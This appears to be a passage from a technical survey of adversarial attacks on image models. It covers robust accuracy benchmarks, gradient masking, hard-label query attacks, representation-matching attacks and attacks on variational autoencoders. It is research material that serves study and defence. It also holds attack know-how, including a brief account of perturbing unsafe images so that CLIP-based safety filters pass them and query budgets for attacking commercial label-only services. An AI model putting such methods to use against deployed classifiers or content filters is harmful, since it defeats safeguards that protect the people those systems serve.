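The protection also depends on the limit used in training. The MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3, the limit it was trained with. Protection requires a large network as well. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some assigned every image to the same class.

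### The best robust accuracy on record

A weak attack makes any defence look good, so researchers now mostly report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD with different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries square patches of colour. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model still labels it correctly under all four attacks. Nobody has to choose a step size, which removes one way of overstating a defence. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

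*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 75.28% accuracy under attack. The same model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, so the attacks make it misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. The model in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored slightly lower under attack, at 74.97%, but higher on unaltered images, at 95.76%.

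The best ImageNet score on the RobustBench leaderboard at 4/255 is 62.12%. The leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a higher score that year, 71.0% under AutoAttack. The ImageNet limit is half the CIFAR-10 limit, so comparing scores on the two datasets doesn't show which task is harder.

Much of the progress since 2017 has come from more data and larger models. Wu and colleagues trained one of their smaller models only on CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.9%. When nine-tenths of the training images came from an image generator, accuracy rose to 73.8%. Wang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter network on more than a billion captioned web images and beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 percentage points.

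Resistance to attack still comes with lower accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared the models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models scored 7.6 points lower on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet.

### What a very large limit should do

Testing a classifier at a very large limit exposes many false claims of robustness. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half of the range from black to white can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier then has to give them all one label, so with ten equally common classes it is right 10% of the time. No training can raise its accuracy above that against a competent attacker, so a higher reported accuracy means the attack was too weak.

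When the limit is large enough that successful perturbations certainly exist, measured accuracy well above chance means the attack has failed to find them. Mądry and colleagues give the example of a paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which reported 70% accuracy at an ε of 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. Such a result also casts doubt on the accuracy measured at small limits with the same attack.

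The usual cause is gradient masking, in which the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction. Suppose a developer adds a layer that rounds every pixel to black or white. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays where it started. Measured accuracy then appears high at every ε. But an attacker can still change what the network receives by ignoring the gradient and pushing dark grey pixels past the midpoint.

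However, passing the check proves little. FGSM reduced Inception v3's accuracy to almost zero at a limit of 128 pixel-value steps, but at smaller limits it failed to fool the model on many images where the iterative method succeeded.

A second check compares attacks that have access to the network with attacks that don't. An attacker who has the network's gradients can ignore them, so an attack without access should never do better than a good attack with it. The results in the CIFAR-10 table above follow this order. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes an automated testing tool that makes this comparison in a screening stage before the main attacks, with a warning threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy.

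### When the attacker sees only labels

Many commercial services return only a label, so the attacker has neither gradients nor probabilities. One family of attacks gets around this by assigning each pixel value a direction, up or down, and searching for the smallest change that alters the label when every value moves by the same amount. The attacker then reverses the direction for a group of pixels and keeps the reversal if a smaller change is now enough. The attack succeeds once the required change is no larger than ε.

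Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, prove that searches of this type can approximate the sign of the gradient, so with enough queries they approach FGSM. Their own version saves queries by basing the first pattern of ups and downs on the image's mix of coarse and fine detail. They tested it on 200 ImageNet photographs per setting. Against a network adversarially trained at 8/255, with at most 1,000 queries per image, success rose steadily with the limit:

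| ε (0-to-1 scale) | File steps | Success rate | Median queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8 | 28.0% | 92 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 50.5% | 73 |
| 0.08 | 20 | 73.5% | 40 |
| 0.10 | 26 | 87.0% | 26 |

Unlike FGSM's curve on Inception v3, this one has no flat stretch. After adversarial training, many predicted labels change only at larger limits, so each increase in ε still changes the labels of more images. A larger limit also means the search takes less computation, because the attacker can stop sooner.

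The same attack at an ε of 0.05 succeeded against ResNet-50, an undefended network, on 37% of the images within 10 queries, 62% within 100 and 95.5% within 1,000. The number of queries therefore matters as much as ε for an attacker who sees only labels. A service that cut users off after 100 queries would have stopped about a third of the attacks that succeed within 1,000.

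## Making one image's representation match another's: Sabour and colleagues, 2015

An attack on a label succeeds as soon as a wrong class's score exceeds the right one's, whatever the other activations are. In November 2015, Sabour and colleagues posted the first version of a paper with a more demanding goal. They took two unrelated photographs, which they call the source and the guide, and altered the source until its activations at a hidden layer nearly matched the guide's. No pixel could change by more than a fixed amount.

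### Why a whole vector is harder to reach than a label

Suppose that the encoder is linear, so it multiplies the list of pixel values by a matrix W. A perturbation r then moves the representation by Wr. If the guide's representation differs from the source's by v, the smallest per-pixel limit that permits an exact match is

the minimum of ‖r‖∞ over all r with Wr = v

To match another image's representation exactly, an attacker has to satisfy one equation for every activation, while changing the same pixels that an untargeted attack on a label can use to satisfy only one inequality.

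Take an encoder with two pixels and two activations, and let the rows of W be (1, 1) and (1, −1). One activation is the sum of the pixels and the other is their difference, so each displacement has exactly one perturbation that produces it:

| Displacement v | Perturbation r | L-infinity norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| (2, 2) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The displacement (2, 2) requires a large perturbation because the two activations always add up to twice the first pixel. To raise both by 2, the attacker has to raise that pixel by 2, and changing the other pixel doesn't reduce that amount.

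An L2 limit of 2 allows both perturbations. The largest per-pixel limit that keeps every perturbation within this L2 limit is 2/√2, or about 1.41, because both pixels may change by the full amount at once. This per-pixel limit allows the first perturbation but not the second. The displacement (2.83, 0) is as long as (2, 2), but the attacker can produce it with the perturbation (1.41, 1.41), which just satisfies the per-pixel limit. With this encoder, the L2 size of the perturbation needed depends only on how far the representation has to move, while its L-infinity size also depends on the direction.

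Studer, Goldstein and colleagues (2014), in *Democratic Representations*, analysed the same minimization for signal processing. Their duality theorem gives another way to calculate the smallest limit:

the maximum of v·z over all z with ‖Wᵀz‖₁ ≤ 1

Each z defines a weighted sum of the activations. This sum is linear, so it can change by at most ε times the L1 norm of its pixel weights. The ε needed for the whole vector is therefore the largest that any of these sums requires. For (2, 2), the sum that requires the largest ε is the unweighted sum of the two activations. It has to rise by 4 and its pixel weights are 2 and 0, so ε must be at least 4/2 = 2.

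### What spare pixels are worth

Photographs usually have far more pixels than a deep layer has activations, so the attacker can choose among many perturbations that produce the same activations. If the example gains a third pixel that raises only the first activation and a fourth that raises only the second, the attacker can produce (2, 2) with the changes (1, 0, 1, 1), and the smallest limit falls from 2 to 1. For (2, 0) it falls from 1 to 2/3. The perturbation (1, 0, 1, 1) has an L2 norm of 1.73, only 6% more than the smallest possible for (2, 2). With spare pixels, the attacker can keep every change small without making the total change much larger.

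Studer and colleagues prove a general version of this. With N pixels and M activations, if every set of M columns of W is linearly independent, then at least N − M + 1 pixels change by the full amount in the solution with the smallest limit. For suitable matrices, including most random ones with many more columns than rows, that limit is at most K‖v‖₂/√N, where K depends on the ratio of N to M. The solution's L2 norm also stays within a constant factor of its minimum.

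CaffeNet has about 38 input values for each of the 4,096 activations in FC7, the late layer that Sabour and colleagues mainly attacked. If FC7 were a linear function of the pixels, at least 150,492 input values (97%) would change by the full limit. CaffeNet is neither linear nor random, so this suggests but does not prove that a match would be easy.

### Matching photographs in CaffeNet

With φ for the activations at the chosen layer, x for the source and g for the guide, the attack is

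minimize ‖φ(x + r) − φ(g)‖₂² over r, subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

Sabour and colleagues solved the optimization problem with L-BFGS-B, a standard method. L-BFGS uses recent gradients to estimate how the gradient is changing, which lets it choose better steps than plain gradient descent. The final B stands for the lower and upper bounds that the method accepts for each variable, and a per-pixel limit is a set of such bounds.

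Sabour and colleagues concede that the L-infinity norm is not the best measure of what people can tell apart, but they prefer it to the L2 norm. A limit of 10 steps in pixel value worked for most images, networks and layers, and they raised it only for layers near the input. Higher limits made the noise easier to see, but they found no photograph in which the guide image was visible. They seem to have judged this by eye.

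The attack did not use class labels, but it usually changed the predicted label to the guide's. With FC7 as the target layer and a limit of 10, CaffeNet assigned the guide's label to 95 of 100 altered images and the source's label to none. For five other networks, 97% to 100% of the altered images received the guide's label.

Sharing a label is weak evidence that two images' representations match, because a class can cover a huge region of activation space. Sabour and colleagues therefore also compared the training images nearest to each altered image at FC7 with those nearest to its guide. The two images had the same three nearest neighbors in 71 of 100 pairs and shared at least two of the three in 95. Only 8% of altered images stayed closer to their source than two images of the source's class typically are to each other.

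Sabour and colleagues also fitted a probability model to the activations of photographs near the guide, and the altered image fitted the model about as well as genuine neighbours did. Images from Szegedy and colleagues' label attack did not fit their surroundings in this way. The label attack also preserved more of the source image's activity. Among the FC7 units active for either the source or the altered image, 39% were active for both after a label attack, compared with only 12% after a representation attack.

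The match is specific to the network under attack, however. When Sabour and colleagues passed images made for one network to the others, those networks misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not as the guide image's class.

### How close the match gets at each layer

Sabour and colleagues measured attack strength by dividing the distance from the altered image to the guide by the distance from the source to the guide. A ratio of 1 means the attack brought the image no closer to the guide, and 0 means a perfect match. A ratio below 0.5 guarantees that the altered image is closer to the guide than to its source. The table gives average ratios for an early layer, Conv2, and for FC7, in the trained CaffeNet and in a copy with random weights.

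| Limit (file steps) | Conv2, trained | Conv2, random | FC7, trained | FC7, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At FC7, the limit did little to keep the representation near the source, although Sabour and colleagues remark that one might expect it to. They tested more than 20,000 pairs at that layer, and even with a limit of 5, the ratio stayed above 0.8 in only 0.1% of them.

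At Conv2, the limit did hinder the attack. Two-thirds of the distance remained at a limit of 10, and nearly half at 25, which is a tenth of the range from black to white. So the claim that a per-pixel limit barely hinders the attack holds for late layers but not for early ones. Raising the limit from 10 to 25 makes the noise two and a half times as strong, and it lowers the fraction of the distance remaining by only 0.07 at FC7, compared with 0.21 at Conv2.

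Layer size explains part of the difference. Conv2 has 186,624 activations, more than the number of values in the input, so the attacker has fewer values to adjust than activations to match. But the attack got closer to the guide at Conv3, which has 64,896 activations, than at Norm2, a layer between Conv2 and Conv3 that has only 43,264. Sabour and colleagues conclude that the relation between a layer's size and the achievable distance is not straightforward. Another likely reason for the difference is that each activation in an early layer depends on only a small patch of the image, while an FC7 activation can depend on the whole image.

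They also showed how the layers differed by reconstructing images from the activations, using a search for an image that produces them. Reconstructions of an altered image from early layers resembled the source, and those from late layers resembled the guide. When they had targeted Conv3, the reconstruction from that layer was a mixture of the two.

### A linear approximation falls short

If the linear explanation of adversarial examples covered these images, an attacker should be able to replace the network with its linear approximation at the source and still get a good match. Sabour and colleagues tried this. They computed the Jacobian J, the matrix that lists how steeply each activation changes with each pixel value, and minimized

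‖φ(x) + Jr − φ(g)‖₂²

under the same per-pixel limit. They then passed the resulting images through the real network. At FC7 the ratio never fell below 0.8, while the full attack brought it down to 0.32 at the smallest limit they tabulated. A larger limit doesn't even guarantee a better result for the linearized attack, because it may only lead the attacker further into a region where the approximation is wrong.

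The 12% overlap in active units suggests why. In a ReLU network, the slopes depend on which units are active. By the time the image resembles the guide at FC7, most of the source's active units there have switched off and others have switched on, so the slopes measured at the source are of little use. L-BFGS-B succeeds because it keeps computing new gradients. The change in slopes, like PGD's advantage over FGSM, counts against the idea that the network is close to linear over the whole region that the limit allows.

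The columns for random weights test whether training on photographs creates the weakness. Sabour and colleagues gave CaffeNet random orthonormal weights (rows at right angles to one another and of length 1) and repeated the attack. At FC7 the results hardly changed. At Conv2 the random network was harder to match, by up to 0.14 in the ratio. Their text puts the gap at no more than 10%, which disagrees with their table. With ordinary random weights, the FC7 ratio was 0.52 at a limit of 5 and matched the trained network's at a limit of around 20. The architecture seems to account for most of the effect in late layers, as they cautiously suggest.

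Later theoretical results are consistent with this, though they cover only single outputs. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies random-weight networks whose layers get smaller from input to output. In most such networks, most inputs have an adversarial perturbation whose L2 norm is roughly the size of one typical pixel value, and gradient descent with small enough steps finds it. CaffeNet isn't such a network, because its Conv2 layer is larger than its input. The near-linearity result in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* covers more network shapes, with a constant number of layers whose widths are polynomially related.

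The linearized attack can fail even if the network is nearly linear over short distances. Flipping one output takes a very short step, and a network can be almost linear over that distance. Moving thousands of activations at once takes a much longer one. CaffeNet's limit of 10 intensity levels per pixel allows a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 15.4, far more than changing a single pixel could produce, and the attacker needs much of that.

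### When a near match is enough

In practice, an attacker seldom needs an exact match. Many face-recognition systems reduce a photograph to a vector of activations, called a descriptor, and accept the person if it is close enough to a stored one. In *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016) compared such systems with a classifier that assigns each photograph to one of 2,622 people. Both were built on the VGG Face network. They set the distance thresholds so that one in a thousand comparisons between different people would be wrongly accepted as a match.

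The attack by Rozsa and colleagues takes repeated gradient steps towards the target's average descriptor. Each step is scaled so that the largest change to any pixel is one intensity level. The attack stops when the system accepts the image or after 500 steps. It sets no fixed limit on the perturbation, so they measured visibility afterwards with a score that aligns the two images and then applies SSIM. Identical images score 1.

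They started from photographs of twelve people and tried to disguise each as every other person in the collection. About 98% of the attempts against the classifier succeeded. Each attacker failed to reach 41 to 45 people, mostly the same ones. Every attempt against the systems that compare descriptors succeeded, generally with less visible changes. For one photograph, the average similarity score was 0.972 for attacks on the classifier's output and 0.989 for attacks on a system that compares the angles between descriptors.

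This can be reconciled with the argument that a vector is harder to reach than a label, because these systems accept any vector within the threshold, while the classifier's target label must score higher than 2,621 others. The difficulty of a representation attack depends on how close the attacker has to get, so a success rate means little without the threshold. Sabour and colleagues had no threshold to meet and got as close as they could.

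### L-infinity and L2 limits on a single response

In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) ran the same large set of attacks with both norms and found almost no difference, although the two-pixel example suggests that the choice of norm can decide whether an attack succeeds. Each of their models predicts the response of a voxel, a small block of tissue in a brain scan, by passing a photograph through an image network and computing a weighted sum of the activations at one layer. The attack is designed to raise or lower that one prediction as much as possible.

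They used an L-infinity limit of 3/255 and an L2 limit of 5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Their images have 150,528 values, and changing every value by 3/255 gives an L2 norm of about 4.6, so the L2 limit permits every change that the L-infinity limit does. The effects of the two attacks had a correlation of 0.97 across all models, people and brain regions. The ranking of the models from most to least sensitive differed slightly between the attacks.

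A high correlation doesn't mean the attacks are equally strong, because one could be half as strong as the other in every case. A high correlation is also expected for a single response. Under the rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the effect of a small perturbation depends on the gradient's L1 norm in one attack and on its L2 norm in the other. These norms rise and fall together as long as the gradients are spread over the pixels in much the same way from model to model.

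Matching a whole vector is a different problem, since the changes that suit one activation may not suit another. McNeal and Ratan Murty derive the size of this effect for an L2 attack on 50 voxels together. The perturbation that moves the group most moves any one voxel only |cos θ| times as far as an attack on that voxel alone would, where θ is the angle between the two perturbations. We therefore can't tell from their correlation whether the two norms are interchangeable for the attack of Sabour and colleagues.

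### Networks that resist matching

Sabour and colleagues attacked undefended networks. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tried to match one image's representation to another's in the last hidden layer of two ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained. They trained the robust network against perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 3. Spread evenly over an image of the usual size, that is about 2 steps on the 0–255 scale per value.

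With the ordinary network, they could consistently get close to the target's representation without moving far from the source. With the robust network, they could do this consistently only when the L2 limit was much larger than the 3 used in training. They then effectively removed the restriction by raising the L2 limit to 1,000, more than twice the distance between an all-black and an all-white picture. The altered image still tended to look like the source for the ordinary network, but it looked like the target for the robust one. Even under a tight limit, where the robust network's match was poor, some recognizable features of the target appeared in the picture.

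Robust training thus makes stronger attacks more visible, because the attacker can hardly change an image's representation without drawing part of the target into the image. Robust training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and here the loss was large. On ImageNet, the robust network classified 57.9% of images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network.

Engstrom and colleagues used L2 limits throughout, but training with a per-pixel limit has a similar effect. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) worked with CLIP, a model that gives images and captions vectors in a common space. They fine-tuned its image encoder so that the worst perturbation within 4 file steps would move an image's vector as little as possible. They then altered a plain grey picture so that its vector would match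 a photograph's. The result looks like noise when made with the original CLIP, but is a recognizable picture of the photograph's subject when made with the fine-tuned version.

This matters for filters that flag a picture when its vector lies close to those of known unsafe images. Croce and colleagues attacked such filters, changing each pixel value by at most 8 file steps to make unsafe pictures pass as safe. The filter with the robust encoder kept 75% accuracy, while the others fell below 40%.

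An image can therefore closely match the target in the attacked model even when nothing else can find the target in the picture. Yang and Zhou (2026) measured this with CLIP encoders in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* They moved each image's vector towards that of a text naming another class, then looked for evidence of that class with a classifier that had no part in the attack. For comparison, they mixed photographs half and half with real pictures of the target class, and these mixtures scored 5.37.

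At a limit of 4 file steps, images from each of the six encoders they tested averaged no more than 0.4. At 64 steps, images from ordinary CLIP averaged about 0.8, and those from the best adversarially trained version averaged 5.24, nearly as much as the half-and-half mixture. Yet ordinary CLIP's vectors ended up closer to the target text than those of the two robust versions in the same test. A stronger optimizer brought the vectors closer still without adding evidence that the separate classifier could detect. The attacked model's similarity score fairly measures how far the attack moved that model, but it can't show that the target has become recognizable. A limit of 64 steps is a quarter of the full pixel range, so even the robust encoders gave strong evidence of the target only when the change was plainly visible.

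### Where the limit was too tight

Sabour and colleagues' attack also failed on some undefended networks. They further trained the ImageNet-trained CaffeNet on Flickr Style, a collection of photographs sorted by visual style. They could still match the class scores at the final layer, but at FC7 the search often stopped far from the guide. They suspect that the extra training had distorted the representation, so that minimizing distance at FC7 was no longer useful. The image size and architecture hadn't changed, so a shortage of pixels can't explain this case.

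It may well explain why Sabour and colleagues had trouble with small images. On LeNet, a small early network, the attack worked for some images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For others, they had to relax the limit on the perturbation until traces of the guide became visible. They give no success rates, so it isn't clear how common these failures were.

Matching a representation is harder on MNIST digits, which have only 784 pixels. For a layer with a few hundred activations, that is two or three input values per activation, compared with 38 at CaffeNet's FC7. Limiting each pixel's change to 10 of the 255 intensity steps also limits the L2 norm to 1.1, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and many of the changes the attacker needs would push black or white pixels out of range. Tabacof and colleagues soon had the same difficulty when they attacked autoencoders trained on digits.

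## Attacking variational autoencoders: Tabacof and colleagues give up the fixed limit, 2016

An autoencoder outputs an image, so an attacker can aim for something more specific than a wrong label. Tabacof and colleagues tried to alter an image slightly so that the autoencoder would reconstruct a completely different image of their choice. They knew of no earlier attack on autoencoders. In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) point out that if people used autoencoders to compress documents, someone could send a harmless-looking contract that the recipient's decoder would turn into a different one.

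Tabacof and colleagues used MNIST digits, reduced to pure black and white, and SVHN, a collection of small colour photographs of house numbers. Each SVHN image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), which their autoencoder compressed into 100 latent variables.

Judging by pixel count alone, the attack should be feasible. Each digit image has 784 pixels and the autoencoder has 20 latent variables, which gives about 39 pixels per variable, close to the 38 input values per activation at CaffeNet's FC7. The attacker has to match both a mean and a variance for each variable, which halves the ratio but still leaves about 20 pixels for each number to be matched.

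### From the output to the latent layer

Tabacof and colleagues first tried to minimize the distance between the output and the target image, but this only blurred the reconstruction. They don't explain why, but the way pixel distances add up suggests a reason. Suppose the original digit and the target digit each cover 100 white pixels and don't overlap. The reconstruction of the original then differs from the target at 200 pixels, an L2 distance of √200, or 14.1. An output that is mid-grey at all 200 pixels is only √50, or 7.1, from the target, although it just shows both digits at half brightness. Each bit of fading reduces the distance, so a search that follows its gradient can easily settle on a blurred image.

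Tabacof and colleagues therefore attacked the latent layer. The decoder's only input is the latent vector, so if the altered image gets the same latent distribution as the target, the decoder will produce the same reconstructions for both.

For ordinary autoencoders they compared latent vectors by their L2 distance. For variational ones they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

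KL(P ‖ Q) = the average of ln(p(z)/q(z)) over values z drawn from P

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For two normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it works out to

ln(σ₂/σ₁) + (σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)/(2σ₂²) − ½

and with several independent latent variables, their divergences add up.

Unlike the L2 distance between the means, the KL divergence also depends on the encoder's uncertainty. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the distributions overlap heavily and the divergence is 0.5. If both standard deviations are 0.1, the distributions hardly overlap and the divergence is 50. Tabacof and colleagues say that the KL divergence worked better than the L2 distance for variational autoencoders, but they give no comparison.

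Write q(x) for the latent distribution that the encoder assigns to image x, and xₜ for the target image. The attack is then

minimize KL(q(xₜ) ‖ q(x + r)) + C · ‖r‖₂² over r, subject to 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

The workshop paper doesn't specify the norm or the order of the two distributions. This version comes from Tabacof (2017), *Exploring Adversarial Images in Deep Neural Networks*, a master's dissertation that repeats the experiments in more detail. The solver is L-BFGS-B, which Sabour and colleagues also used.

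The order matters because the KL divergence isn't symmetric. If the means agree, the target's standard deviation is 0.1 and the altered image's is 1, the divergence is 1.8 with the target first and 47 with the altered image first. Tabacof's version therefore penalizes a latent distribution that is too wide only lightly, and such a distribution would make the decoder's pictures vary from draw to draw. *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) credits the attack to Tabacof and colleagues but puts the altered image first and doesn't square the norm, so results reported for "the latent attack" in two papers may come from different attacks.

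### "Too restrictive"

This attack penalizes the perturbation but sets no fixed limit on its size. Tabacof and colleagues explain that Goodfellow and colleagues and Sabour and colleagues had instead limited the L-infinity norm to keep the distortion imperceptible. Tabacof's group found this limit "too restrictive" because the reconstructions looked too different from the target images.

Tabacof and colleagues give no figures for that judgement, which is half of the dispute over the per-pixel limit. They don't state which ε they tried, on how many images, with which solver, or how close the reconstructions came. The dissertation repeats the sentence without adding detail. The page published with their code lists experiments on autoencoders and classifiers, but doesn't mention a run with a per-pixel limit.

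The sentence also applies the norm to the wrong quantity. It says the two earlier papers chose an L-infinity norm for Δ, the symbol for the distance between two representations, but both papers applied that norm to the perturbation. Sabour and colleagues limited the change to each pixel and measured the distance between representations with the Euclidean norm, while Goodfellow and colleagues didn't compare representations.

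This is probably a writing mistake, since Tabacof and colleagues mention making the distortion imperceptible in the same sentence. If they did compare latent vectors by their largest single difference, they weren't testing the per-pixel limit, and the attack would have been poor because the gradient of a maximum usually involves only one latent variable at a time.

Elsewhere, Tabacof and colleagues describe both papers as keeping the distortion below the rounding error of the image file, but Sabour and colleagues allowed 10 file steps, 20 times the largest rounding error, and Goodfellow and colleagues allowed 64 on MNIST. If Tabacof and colleagues tested a limit as small as the rounding error, the attack's failure is unsurprising. When they call the limit "too restrictive", they are therefore reporting a failed attempt under unknown conditions. The evidence on how hard autoencoders are to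 attack has to come from their published experiments.

### A curve in place of a success rate

Because a reconstruction offers no clear test of success, Tabacof and colleagues ran the attack with 100 values of C, from 2⁻²⁰ (about a millionth) to 2²⁰ (about a million), each about a third larger than the last. They repeated this for 25 random original-target pairs, giving 2,500 perturbations for each model. They attacked a variational and an ordinary autoencoder on each dataset.

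A variational autoencoder's output is random, so they reconstructed each altered image 100 times and averaged the distance to the target. They then plotted two quantities against each other.

The distortion is the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by the L2 distance between the original and the target. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means a change large enough to replace the original with the target.

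The remaining distance is the L2 distance from the output to the target image, rescaled to be 1 when the autoencoder receives the unaltered original and 0 when it receives the target itself. The rescaling is needed because an autoencoder doesn't reproduce even the target perfectly. If the output for the original is 11 from the target and the output for the target is 4 from it, an output 7.5 away has a remaining distance of (7.5 − 4)/(11 − 4), or 0.5.

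Both axes use the L2 norm, so a point doesn't show how large the change to any one pixel was.

### Distortion buys similarity at a nearly constant rate

Perturbations as small as those that fool classifiers left the reconstructions almost unchanged. Tabacof and colleagues had to distort the input heavily to bring the output very close to the target. By choosing C by hand, they could find compromises in which the output approached the target and the input still resembled the original. They show one such pair for each dataset.

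As distortion increased, the remaining distance to the target fell almost in a straight line, without the sudden drop Tabacof and colleagues had hoped for. Each gain in similarity therefore required a proportional increase in distortion, for both datasets and both kinds of autoencoder. The curve then bent sharply and went flat. They call this bend a hinge, and it marks the point where the latent representation essentially equals the target's, so more distortion can't improve the output.

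An encoder and decoder that were both linear would behave in much the same way. If a perturbation r moves the latent vector all the way to the target's, then r/2, which has half the L-infinity norm, moves both the latent vector and the output halfway. When the trade-off curve is straight, the attack's effect is therefore proportional to the per-pixel limit, and there is no threshold at which the attack suddenly starts to work.

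However, a straight line alone is weak evidence of a successful attack. Cross-fading the original into the target, by mixing in 10%, 20% and so on, would also give a straight line, from no distortion to a distortion of 1, if the autoencoder reproduced the mixtures faithfully. The attack does better than cross-fading only because its hinge comes earlier, well before 1 in these experiments.

Tabacof and colleagues measured resistance by the position of the hinge. Variational autoencoders resisted slightly better than ordinary ones, and MNIST models much better than SVHN models. The second result didn't surprise them, since large, complex models generally seem easier to attack. The MNIST and SVHN models differ in the number of inputs, the number of latent variables and the type of network, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. Because the MNIST digits are black and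 white, the attacker also can't make changes that would push a pixel out of range.

### Why classifiers seem to give way suddenly

Tabacof and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on classifiers for the two datasets, with C between 2⁻¹⁰ and 2²⁰, and recorded the probabilities of the original class and the attacker's class. Here they did see a sudden change, with the probabilities hardly moving at first and then swapping places within a narrow range of distortion.

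They then converted each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)). With two classes, this equals the difference between the two logits, and with ten it is close to the difference between the class's logit and the largest of the others. The curves became nearly straight, consistent with the logit plot that Goodfellow and colleagues had made for one digit. The softmax had obscured the fact that the attack changed the classifier's scores in proportion to the distortion.

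In this example, the correct class of a two-class classifier starts with a logit lead of 6, which shrinks by 2 for each unit of distortion. An autoencoder under attack reaches its hinge at 6 units of distortion.

| Distortion | Lead in logits | Probability of the correct class | Autoencoder's remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | 99.8% | 1.00 |
| 2 | +2 | 88% | 0.67 |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 0.33 |
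| 6 | −6 | 0.2% | 0.00 |

The lead and the remaining distance both change in equal steps from row to row, but the probability falls mostly between 2 and 4 units. At 4 units the attack on the classifier is practically complete, while the autoencoder's output still has a third of the distance to the target left to cover and may look like a blend.

Tabacof and colleagues conclude that the softmax helps the attacker by allowing much better compromises between distortion and effect. The softmax explains the shape of the probability curve, but only part of the difference in difficulty. A classifier's label depends on which logit is largest, so in the example the label flips at 3 units of distortion with or without the softmax. The classifier is easier to attack because the attacker can stop once the lead falls below zero, while the attacker of an autoencoder has to go nearly all the way to the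 hinge.

A person looking at the reconstruction also applies something like a threshold, since at some point the blurred 4 starts to look more like a 9. Tabacof and colleagues measured pixel distances and didn't ask people what they saw. If they had, their curves might have shown a sudden change for autoencoders as well.

### Turning the curve into a score

Tabacof and colleagues compared their curves by eye. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2016 paper, called these curves distortion–distortion plots and scored each one by the area under it between a distortion of 0 and 1, multiplied by 100. A low score means the attack gets close to the target with little distortion, and a score near 100 means it gets hardly any closer to the target.

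A curve that falls in a straight line to a hinge at distortion h and then stays at zero encloses a triangle with an area of h/2, so a hinge at 0.5 gives a score of 25. Faithful reconstructions of a simple cross-fade would score 50.

They tested a simple variational autoencoder with fully connected layers, a convolutional one, and DRAW, which builds its output step by step. At each step, DRAW's encoder receives the difference between the input and the picture so far. Tabacof and colleagues had suggested in 2016 that this feedback might make DRAW more robust. With its attention mechanism switched on, DRAW reads and draws one patch at a time.

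Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues ran DRAW with and without attention, and with 1 or 16 steps, bringing the total to six models. They trained each on MNIST, SVHN and CelebA (celebrity faces), with a small and a large latent layer, and attacked each at the latent layer and at the output. That gives 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 treatments. Each treatment covered 20 image pairs and 51 values of C, including zero, with 128 runs of each combination to average out the randomness. In total they made about 9.4 million attacks.

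These are the average scores from *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*:

| Model | Attack on the latent layer | Attack on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Simple variational autoencoder | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional variational autoencoder | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW without attention, 1 step | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW with attention, 1 step | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW without attention, 16 steps | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW with attention, 16 steps | 95 | 47 |

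On the simple model, the output attack did nearly as well as the latent attack. In 2016, Tabacof and colleagues had given up on attacking the output because it only blurred the reconstruction, and the later paper doesn't discuss the difference. Since the score uses pixel distance, a blurred output could also count as a partial success.

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues found that no attack on any model reproduced the target well without an immediately visible change to the input. They base this on five random pairs from each dataset, and for each pair they show an attack from the middle of the curve rather than the most convincing one.

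The scores also allow a rough check of whether a fixed limit is "too restrictive". If an original and its target differ by a root-mean-square amount D per value, a per-pixel limit of ε caps the distortion at ε/D, whatever the image size. Two black-and-white digits that differ in 150 of their 784 pixels have a D of 0.44. For these digits, the limit of 10 file steps used by Sabour and colleagues caps the distortion at 0.09, and the MNIST limit used by Goodfellow and colleagues caps it at 0.57.

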